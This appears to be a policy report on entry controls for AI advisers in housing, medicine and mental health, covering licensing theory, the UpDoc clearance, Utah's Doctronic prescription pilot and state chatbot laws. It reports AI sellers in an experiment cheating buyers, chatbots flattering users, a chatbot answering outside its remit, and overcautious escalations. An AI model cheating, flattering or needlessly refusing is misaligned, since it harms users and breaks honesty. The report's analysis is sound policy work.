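# Entry controls for organisations that offer AI advice in medicine, mental health, law and finance

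## What is an entry control, and when can one be justified?

An entry control is a legal condition that an organisation must meet before it may offer a service. Medicine has long had them. In 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to license physicians (National Governors Association, *Levels of Occupational Regulation*, 2022). Organisations now offer the public AI systems that advise on illness, distress, legal disputes and money. Lawmakers have to decide whether to make these organisations pass a check before they open or to rely on post-hoc enforcement alone, meaning the lawsuits, fines, injunctions and recalls that follow a breach or a harm.

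Housing is a manageable example because AI tools that advise tenants already exist. In January 2025, the nonprofit Housing Court Answers launched Roxanne, a chatbot that helps New York renters document repair problems, write to landlords and file complaints with the city, according to LawSites' *AI-Powered Tool Launches to Help New York Tenants Enforce Their Repair Rights* (2025). The University of Chicago Law School's free tool, LeaseChat, reads an uploaded lease, flags unusual clauses and sets out the tenant's local rights, as beSpacific's *University of Chicago Law School AI Lab Launches LeaseChat* describes.

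Suppose a start-up wants to sell something similar. It pays a large AI company for access to a language model, adds instructions and a library of housing law, and puts its own brand on the result. The start-up is the deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users under its own name. The AI company is the developer, which trained the underlying model. The chatbot is an AI adviser if it fits its answers to a tenant's own circumstances ("your landlord has missed the deadline, so file this form") rather than only stating housing law in general terms.

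### From notification to licensing

Under *notification*, the start-up sends a regulator a short form with its name, its address and a description of the service. The regulator has no power to reject the form, and the start-up can open the same day. If it refuses to file, it breaks the law and risks a fine.

*Registration* puts the firm on an official list and requires it to disclose information such as test results or a contact for complaints. An official checks that the file is complete, which might take days or weeks, and sends it back only if something is missing. A firm that files false information can lose its place on the list and with it the right to operate. In American occupational law, the word often means something less demanding. The National Governors Association describes registration as giving the state a name, an address and a list of services, with no proof of training.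 Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registers of advanced models and autonomous AI agents as infrastructure that a government needs before it can write and apply sensible rules.

*Certification* adds an assessor's judgment. The start-up gives its documentation and a working copy of the chatbot to a qualified assessor, public or private, who tests it against a standard, perhaps for a few months. A firm that fails or never applies may still sell its service, but it cannot display the certification mark. A credential's name does not always show which kind of control it is. A "certified nurse aide" cannot work in an American nursing facility without the certificate, so the National Governors Association classes the credential as a de facto licence.

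*Licensing* prohibits offering the service without prior permission. The start-up files evidence about its owners, finances, testing and supervision, and a regulator decides whether to grant a licence. The wait could last months, during which the firm earns nothing from the product, and a refusal shuts it out of the market unless it wins an appeal. Operating without a licence is an offence. The regulator can also limit, suspend or withdraw a licence after granting it. Licensing requires an agency and a set of standards, which would take months if not years to create, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*.

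Milton Friedman saw no good reason to go beyond certification. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) reports his argument that concerns about quality justify certificates at most, since trained barbers can display theirs and customers can choose. That works as long as customers notice the certificate, understand what it covers and bear the loss themselves if they ignore it. Nebraska's code, as quoted by the National Governors Association, allows licensing more readily. It favours licensing where the potential harm is serious, practitioners work independently and nobody can supervise them closely, the scope of practice has a clear boundary, and the work does not consist mainly of things anyone may do. The tenant chatbot fits this test badly. Wrong advice can lead to someone losing their home, but a supervisor could read all of the chatbot's conversations, which no one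 can do with a solicitor's. The boundary between explaining a statute and advising on it is also far from clear.

There are three other instruments besides these four. Under a prohibition, the start-up cannot apply to anyone for permission. A regulatory sandbox waives named rules for a limited time so that a firm can run a supervised trial. The firm applies with a test plan, and the regulator chooses which firms take part. Those it rejects remain under the ordinary rules. A safe harbour protects a deployer from prosecution or liability if it meets stated conditions.

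*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes the economic case for safe harbours. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm faces unpredictable lawsuits, and some useful firms stay out of the market. If the state sets a safety standard in advance and lets compliance reduce or cancel liability, it can draw those firms in. A check before launch can do the same, so an entry control is not always purely a burden on the firm that passes it. Under earlier American rules, for example, approval of a medical device in the highest-risk class could shield its maker from some claims, as Mansi and Riedl (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*.

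### What the gate controls

A lawyer's licence covers the person, their competence and their work together. For an AI adviser, the corresponding controls are separate. The state can control the *organisation*, through rules on who owns it, whether it carries insurance and how it handles complaints. It can control the *product*, which is a particular version of the chatbot running on a particular model. Or it can control the *act of advising*, for example by allowing only licensed professionals to recommend whether to withhold rent.

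Whether a control applies to the organisation, the product or the act matters most when the product changes. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the start-up is the same organisation with the same owners and insurance, but its product is no longer the one an assessor tested. A control on the organisation still applies after the change but may miss a real deterioration. A control on the product catches the deterioration but requires a fresh assessment for each update. A rule about acts applies whichever model is used, but someone has to monitor what the chatbot tells people. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an argument for controlling the organisation, under which the algorithm would be unlicensed and the companies that develop and deploy it would be responsible for accuracy testing,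 human oversight, record-keeping and foreseeable harm.

### Why buyers cannot judge advice

Tenants would need less protection if they could tell good advice from bad. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant to accept her landlord's offer of one month's rent as compensation. She accepts, the landlord fixes the boiler, and she leaves a good review. She never learns that a court would have awarded her four months' rent.

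Economists call services like this credence goods. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) take their key feature to be that buyers do not know what quality they need. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish this from a rival definition, under which buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food. Advice partly fits both definitions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) add that the buyer often cannot verify the service even after consuming it. Writers on AI sometimes use the term more loosely. Mansi and Riedl, for example, apply it to anything whose quality the consumer learns only after purchase, which would include a restaurant meal. The difference matters for policy because diners can punish a bad restaurant by staying away, while the tenant with the boiler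 does not know that she should stay away from the service that advised her.

Average accuracy does not help her much either. According to Thomson Reuters, Roxanne's makers wanted accuracy above 95% before release, and the tool was already outperforming human workers. Even that demanding target allows nearly one wrong answer in twenty, and she would have no way to tell which one was wrong. Even a correct statement of the law may fall short of advice. A University of Sussex article describes a renter for whom an AI had found all the relevant rules, but who still lacked a sense of what they could do for her.

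We can work out the damage to a market using a simple game that Erlei (2025) ran with people and with language models in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and gains 10 if the seller solves it. The seller always knows which problem the buyer has. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

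If nothing constrains a selfish seller, it always supplies the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two posted prices, *p*. The buyer expects this, values a visit at 0.5 × 10 − *p*, and goes only if that is at least 1.6. With whole-number prices, competition drives *p* down to 3. Buyers then average 2 and sellers 1, a total of 3 per visit, compared with 6 under honest treatment. Human pairs did better than this theory predicts, because some sellers were honest and some buyers trusted them. When language models played both sides with no liability rule, Erlei recorded no successful transactions, because the sellers priced aggressively and the buyers distrusted them.

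### Regulation or liability

Making the seller liable for unsolved problems improved the human markets in that experiment. But the liability was perfect, because the rules prevented the seller from leaving a big problem unsolved. Real liability works through lawsuits. The standard account of when lawsuits suffice is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), which identifies four considerations.

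One factor is who knows more about the risk. Where firms understand their own dangers better than any official, a uniform rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others, so it is better to let each firm weigh its precautions against the damages it might owe. Our start-up knows its users and its logs, while a regulator sees many firms and may know housing law better. But the developer also has some of the relevant knowledge, and it is neither the regulator nor the firm a tenant would naturally sue.

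Liability also gives a firm too little reason to take care if the firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In the standard model, a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*y* instead, because it cannot lose more than it has. As an invented example, suppose a start-up has $100,000, an error would cost tenants $2 million, and a $50,000 precaution would cut the chance of the error by ten percentage points. The precaution would save tenants $200,000 on average but save the firm only $10,000, so the firm would skip it. Compulsory insurance or a minimum-capital rule would narrow this gap, but both are themselves entry controls and could also exclude a poor nonprofit whose chatbot does far more good than harm.

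Shavell's third consideration is the chance that the injurer would escape suit. The tenant who settled for one month's rent will not sue if she doesn't suspect anything went wrong, and if she does, she would have to show that she would otherwise have won more. His last consideration is administrative cost. Courts spend money only when someone brings a claim, whereas a regulator has to process every applicant, so liability costs less where harm is rare. This advantage shrinks when thousands of people each have a small claim that is expensive to prove.

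Small deployers' inability to pay for the harm their AI advice causes and the low chance that they will be sued are both fairly strong reasons to favour regulation over liability. The regulator's limited knowledge is a reason to favour liability. A mixture of the two seems likely to do better than either alone, which is also the general result in Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). But the reasons for regulation do not by themselves justify an entry control, because an inspector can enforce safety rules on firms that are already open, and post-market monitoring, the continuing measurement of a service in use, can find problems that users have not reported.

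### A test for a gate

American regulators have had to balance costs against benefits under presidential orders since 1981, as NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), from a federal advisory committee, notes. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, put two questions to any proposed AI rule: whether compliance would materially reduce the harm in view at a feasible cost, and whether compliance is possible in the first place. For an entry control, the cost-benefit part fits on one line. A gate is worth having if

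q·s·H > (1 − q)·f·B + C

Here *q* is the share of applicants whose service would do more harm than good, *s* is the share of these harmful applicants that the entry control stops, and *H* is the harm each would have done. *B* is the benefit each good applicant would have brought, *f* is the share of that benefit the public loses to refusal or delay, and *C* is the cost per applicant of running the entry control.

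The figures below are invented. In the base case, one applicant in ten would do $1 million of harm if admitted, and the entry control stops 60% of these harmful applicants. A good applicant brings $200,000 of benefit, but refusals and delays remove 15% of that. Each review costs $20,000.

| Case | Harm averted (left side) | Cost (right side) | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $60,000 | $47,000 | Yes |
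| Gate stops only 40% of harmful applicants | $40,000 | $47,000 | No |
| Refusal and delay destroy 30% of the benefit | $60,000 | $74,000 | No |
| Enforcement after launch would halve the harm anyway | $30,000 | $47,000 | No |
| Harm and benefit per firm both ten times larger | $600,000 | $290,000 | Yes |

Modest changes reverse the answer. Advocates of licensing most easily overlook the row on enforcement. *H* should include only the harm that courts and inspectors would have failed to prevent, so the better they work, the less an entry control adds. In the last row, the cost of review has almost no effect for very large deployers, and the comparison depends on *s* and *f*. Those two tend to rise together, because an examiner who refuses more doubtful applicants will also refuse more good ones. The application form will also deter some good firms from applying, and their lost benefit belongs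 in *f* even though it won't appear in any regulator's statistics.

The inequality compares having an entry control with having none. To choose between two controls, such as registration and licensing, one would subtract the right side from the left for each and pick the control with the larger result. A cheap register that stops few bad firms can be better than an expensive licence that stops many. The split into harmful and good applicants is crude, because the same chatbot may help most tenants and seriously harm a few.

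### Alignment failures and capability errors

The number of harmful services a gate stops depends on what is wrong with them. A capability error is a mistake a system makes because it lacks the knowledge or skill to do better. For example, if the start-up's library holds last year's statute, the chatbot may tell a tenant she has thirty days to reply to an eviction notice when the legislature has cut the period to fourteen. An alignment failure occurs when a system doesn't do what the user's interests and the deployer's stated purpose require, even though it could have.

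In Erlei's game, the AI sellers always received a correct diagnosis, so ignorance cannot explain how they treated buyers. In one version, buyers could see which treatment they got, and the sellers had data from earlier games between people. The sellers set sensible prices and attracted more customers, but gave the cheap treatment to many who needed the thorough one. Sellers in the game could earn more by cheating, so we cannot use it to estimate how often a real tenant adviser would do the same. Writing concern for others into the models' objective reduced the cheating, which suggests where to look for a remedy.

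Real cases are often harder to classify. The chatbot Roxanne should answer only questions about repairs, but it occasionally answered unrelated ones when Brick Underground, a New York property site, tested it. It may have failed to recognise that those questions were out of bounds, or it may have recognised this and answered anyway. One way to find out is to ask it whether such a question falls within its remit. A correct reply would suggest that it could recognise the limit.

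The same method exposes flattery, if the examiner uses it. A chatbot that states the law on withholding rent correctly when asked in neutral terms may still agree with a tenant who says she has already stopped paying and is sure she is right. An exam made up of neutral questions would catch a chatbot that relies on an outdated statute but pass one that flatters users, so *s* could be high for capability errors and close to zero for flattery at the same gate.

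## What permission does an AI need to give medical advice?

American law already requires some medical software to pass a review before launch. Whether an AI adviser needs this review depends more on what its maker claims about it than on what it tells patients.

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, while the states regulate medical practice. A company cannot sell a medical device, a category that includes some software, without meeting the FDA's rules. Each state licenses the people who may diagnose, treat and prescribe, and punishes those who do so without a licence. Congress separated these roles by barring the FDA from interfering with how a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient. This division works well enough when a doctor uses a thermometer, but software that questions a patient and then decides on treatment resembles both a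 device and a practitioner, so its deployer may need permission from both the FDA and the state.

### When software becomes a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The FDA infers this largely from labels, advertisements and instructions. A company can sell an app that helps people keep regular bedtimes without the FDA's permission. If the company starts advertising that the app detects sleep apnoea, the app becomes a device, even if the software is unchanged.

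Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another covers decision support software that doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, makes its recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional check the basis for them. An app that makes its recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for this second exclusion, even if it explains the basis for them. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software, including simple tools that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor.

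Most other patient-facing products need the FDA's permission before they can be sold. If someone already sells a similar device with the same intended use (a "predicate"), the company can file a 510(k), an application to show that its product is substantially equivalent. If there is no predicate, it can ask for a De Novo classification, in which the FDA writes controls for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. A 510(k) is formally called a "premarket notification", but in practice it works as a licence for a product, because the company cannot sell until the FDA gives a favourable answer.

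The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026. It relaxed its approach to wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure for wellness purposes, and to software that gives a clinician a single recommendation where only one makes clinical sense. It did not say specifically when a consumer chatbot that discusses someone's symptoms becomes a device.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FDA's device rules as long as their makers avoid medical claims. Suppose a developer markets a chatbot for writing, coding and everyday questions, and its terms tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis. A user uploads her blood results and asks whether to stop taking her statin. The answer is medical advice in the ordinary sense, but the developer can argue that it never intended the product for that use. A start-up that tunes the same model for heart patients, tests it with cardiologists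 and advertises it for that purpose has made a medical device and must comply with the FDA's rules. The federal rules therefore place the heaviest burden on the company that has probably done the most checking. State laws against unlicensed practice could in principle apply to either company, but legislatures wrote them with human practitioners in mind.

### UpDoc: conversation around a fixed calculation

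UpDoc, which makes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, took the 510(k) route. The FDA received its application (K253281) on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later, on 23 December. According to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced on 25 June 2026 the clearance of what it called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

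The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an insulin-dosing app with far less discretion than a doctor. A clinician prescribes the app and enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or speaking to a "Conversation Service". The software then computes the next dose from the clinician's settings. By default, it cannot change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

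UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients key their numbers. The FDA's clearance papers (2025) describe conversation as a new way to enter data, alongside some added safety features. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and clinicians could operate it correctly, but did no clinical testing. In a relevant trial published in 2023, a voice-based system improved insulin adherence and glucose control compared with standard care, as Digital Health Insights reports. But the trial finished in December 2022, and UpDoc began describing its technology as built on large language models only in 2024, so the trial supports the general idea more than the version on sale.

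Until late 2025, the FDA had authorised no device based on generative AI. People could easily have kept reporting this into 2026, because the agency's papers on UpDoc never mention a language model. The public database lists UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". The claim that it uses a language model comes from the company. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, left open whether UpDoc was referring to this clearance or a newer one. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications. McGuireWoods connects the announcement to the December letter, which seems the more natural reading. If that is right, the FDA has cleared a device that contains a generative model, but has not cleared such a model to choose a treatment.

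Most of the remaining risk is in the conversation. Innolitics argues that the important question is whether the model extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place. If a patient says "one-forty, no, sorry, two-forty" and the model records 140, the calculator will give a correct dose for the wrong reading. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit off" may or may not have reported a symptom, and whether the safety lock engages depends on how the model interprets the remark.

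The FDA also approved a plan for later changes. UpDoc may add insulins, languages and new ways of entering data without a new application, provided that its tests succeed and the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan does not list replacing the language model, so before switching models UpDoc would have to judge under the general rules whether the switch could significantly affect safety, and file again if so. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment because the public papers do not name the current model.

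### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Doctronic, a health technology company, launched a free AI health chatbot in September 2023 and had counted more than 14 million chats by the time it applied to Utah for regulatory relief. It applied because it wanted its AI to renew prescriptions. A chatbot can discuss a patient's blood pressure tablets, but a pharmacist needs an order from someone with authority to prescribe before dispensing them.

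The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, creates a regulatory sandbox for one company, Doctronic, and one task, renewing prescriptions. The state's licensing division promised that, for twelve months, it would not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI authorises a renewal. It made a similar promise to physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions but who have no direct contact with the patient. Other laws still apply, injured patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

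A patient first proves who they are and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new diagnoses and recent tests. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of 191 renewable drugs included psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excluded controlled substances and injectables.

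The evidence in Doctronic's application varied in relevance. The company cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. It covered people with new complaints, whereas the pilot is mostly about long-term medicines, where the danger is often a change that nobody has noticed.

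Human review falls away in three phases:

- In phase one, which covered the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare reports that phase two requires review of a 10% sample of cases, but the signed agreement requires review of every case. Utah has since tightened the rules for leaving phase one, so that each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

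If 250 renewals go by without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual rule for a 95% bound is three divided by the number of cases). After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, the bound falls to 0.24%. Checking only a sample is a much weaker way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample about 65%. By phase three the programme would depend largely on pharmacists, patients and Doctronic's own automated monitoring to find rare errors.

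### The first five months

The pilot went live in January 2026, and in May the state published results from its first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, that comes to roughly:

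| Outcome | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, first physician wants more information | 65 |
| AI escalates, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates, physician thinks it too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's own physicians supplied these judgments, though the state has started an independent review. Even if they are honest, the company's physicians may tend to agree with a recommendation already on the screen. In another published figure, at least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had doubts, so the second review could raise this figure but not lower it.

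A larger problem is that the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney diagnosis and the AI's questions don't uncover it, the AI and the physician will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The figures therefore show fairly well how the AI weighs the facts it has, but much less about whether it finds the facts it needs. They also don't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have with an ordinary renewal, because the data include no comparison group and no health outcomes.

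The overcautious escalations may matter most for what happens next. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. The Office called overcaution welcome in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Some of those 87 patients per 1,000 probably waited for a physician needlessly, so tuning could help patients like them. But the 91% comes from the system before any such tuning, so a system tuned to approve more would need a new round of full review before anyone relied on that number.

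The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit after the pilot had been live for about three months. An outside red team (testers who deliberately attack a system) had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

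### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because they are a chance to adjust doses, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that a physician was still checking every renewal, so patients were already receiving the standard of care. They also said that the board's role is advisory, complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting, and invited them to review the data and comment on future proposals. The argument about physician checks is a good answer for phase one but a weaker answer to the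 board's main worry, because phase one is meant to lead to phases in which no physician checks renewals first. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made some concessions in May. The analysis in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) begins with the information missing from the patient's file. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show a recent blood test, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which would matter for someone taking an antidepressant. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain the full medical record before any renewal.

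The Office replied that ordinary renewals often happen without a full medical record. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, telehealth firms renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. The Office conceded that a full record helps most with long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot is for. It also estimated that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring a full record might exclude the people with most to gain. As a compromise, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

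That compromise depends on the drug list, and the Office's reasoning about the list is weak. It defended the lighter rule partly by saying that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory values for three listed drugs that affect blood clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for patients on a fourth, the diuretic chlorthalidone. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Utah later removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

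The Office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company could not be held liable for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Utah now tells participants that they cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must either carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves. But letting a thinly funded start-up insure itself would give patients little protection. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out how to divide responsibility between the company and the named physician, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

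Utah emphasises that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for clinicians have not changed. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division gave up much of its power to discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. From phase two onwards, that person may be responsible for a renewal that no physician has read.

### New pilots and the federal question

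Doctronic's agreement ran until October 2026, and going further required a new decision from the state. In November the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still listed Doctronic among its pilots but had not recorded an extension. By then the office and the board had a joint working group, and the state had promised to send new proposals to third-party evaluators.

The programme has also grown. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines other than benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality or mania. August AI will handle routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reported that neither company had started by early October.

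Nolla Health's pilot is a bigger step because its AI issues first prescriptions. The AI assesses adults with acne from photographs and structured questions, and chooses among approved creams and gels. It cannot prescribe tablets or treat severe cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after they are issued, and later they review a weekly sample. The state describes stricter safeguards at the start, with two independent physicians approving every prescription, but less frequent checks later.

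The state also says that review in these newer pilots can be reduced only if physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has not missed any condition that should have stopped it. Doctronic's results would fail that test at 91% agreement, or pass it at 97% if one counts the second physician. A numerical standard is useful, but the state needs to decide how to count agreement before the results come in.

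None of these agreements can waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the case of Nolla whether the product is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it before the pilot began. The same question applies to Doctronic. Its software looks very much like a device, because it assesses patients and decides whether treatment should continue, and at least after phase one it does more than support a professional who checks its reasoning. States regulate the work of doctors, but the federal definition of a device has no exception for software that replaces one. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, so the question has little practical effect for now. As a result, Doctronic makes a broader clinical judgment under a state waiver, without FDA intervention,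 while UpDoc went through federal review to carry out a physician's dosing rule.

Federal law is another obstacle, because it requires a prescription drug to be ordered by a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if state law authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's agreement would meet at most the state requirement, and may not meet even that, because a promise not to prosecute is different from a law that grants authority. The bill doesn't specify what the FDA should test. An August 2026 proposal from the agency focuses on competency, which is much closer to how states examine doctors than to a comparison with an older calculator.

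### Europe and the United Kingdom

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so it usually doesn't cover a general chatbot with no medical claims. Products it does cover face a more demanding check than a 510(k). Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least, rising to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a national government, must certify the device before sale. The manufacturer must also supply a clinical evaluation. An insulin adviser like UpDoc would probably be in class IIb or III, and its maker would struggle to get it certified without clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act will add duties for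 devices that need a notified body, but these do not apply yet. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification rule, which would put more software in the lower classes.

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives. Much software that advises patients falls into class I there, so the manufacturer declares compliance itself and registers the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency has announced plans to move much of this software into higher classes. It also considers a general-purpose language model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so a company may need a notified body's certificate to sell a symptom adviser in Belfast even if its own declaration is enough in London.

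## How do regulators treat AI offered as mental health support?

Rules vary more in mental health than in the other three fields. A company that sells a chatbot for people with depression can operate in Utah if it follows disclosure and privacy rules. Illinois could fine the same company up to $10,000 per violation for offering therapy without a licensed human conducting it. California lets the company operate as long as neither its advertising nor the chatbot's replies imply that a licensed clinician is answering.

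The number of states that ban AI therapy depends on how a ban is defined. In November, Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Two weeks earlier, Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for an app maker, listed only Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. Moen left out any law that was not readable in an official source, which may be why Colorado and Maine are missing. There is a better reason to leave out Tennessee, because its law stops people presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional but does not ban the service itself.

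| Law | Who must comply | What triggers it | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Any person or company | Providing or offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation; $10,000 per violation | Unclear; probably not if nobody offers it as therapy |
| Nevada, 2025 | Anyone who operates or provides an AI system | Claiming that it can give professional care, or programming it specifically to do so | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; $15,000 per violation | Mostly not |
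| Tennessee, 2026 | Anyone who advertises or presents an AI system | Presenting it as a qualified mental health professional | Consumer protection law, including private suits; $5,000 per violation | Only if someone presents it that way |
| California AB 489, 2025 | Developers and deployers | Wording that implies a licensed human is giving the care | The relevant licensing board; each use is a separate violation | Yes, but only for what it claims to be |
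| Utah, 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Therapist-like conversation that users would reasonably take for help with a condition | Division of Consumer Protection; $2,500 per violation | Possibly |

### Bans on the service

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover many services, including a chatbot that calms someone before an exam. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Peer support must come from people who have experienced mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot cannot qualify for that exemption.

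Hiring a psychologist would not make a therapy chatbot legal in Illinois. She may use AI to schedule appointments and keep notes, and it may draft a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves it. She may not let it communicate therapeutically with her clients or detect their emotions. The company therefore has no licence to apply for and no supervised version of the service to fall back on. (The drafting is odd in places. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these limits do not obviously apply to a psychiatrist. Read literally, the Act also stops a psychiatrist from offering psychotherapy, which the legislature can hardly have meant.)

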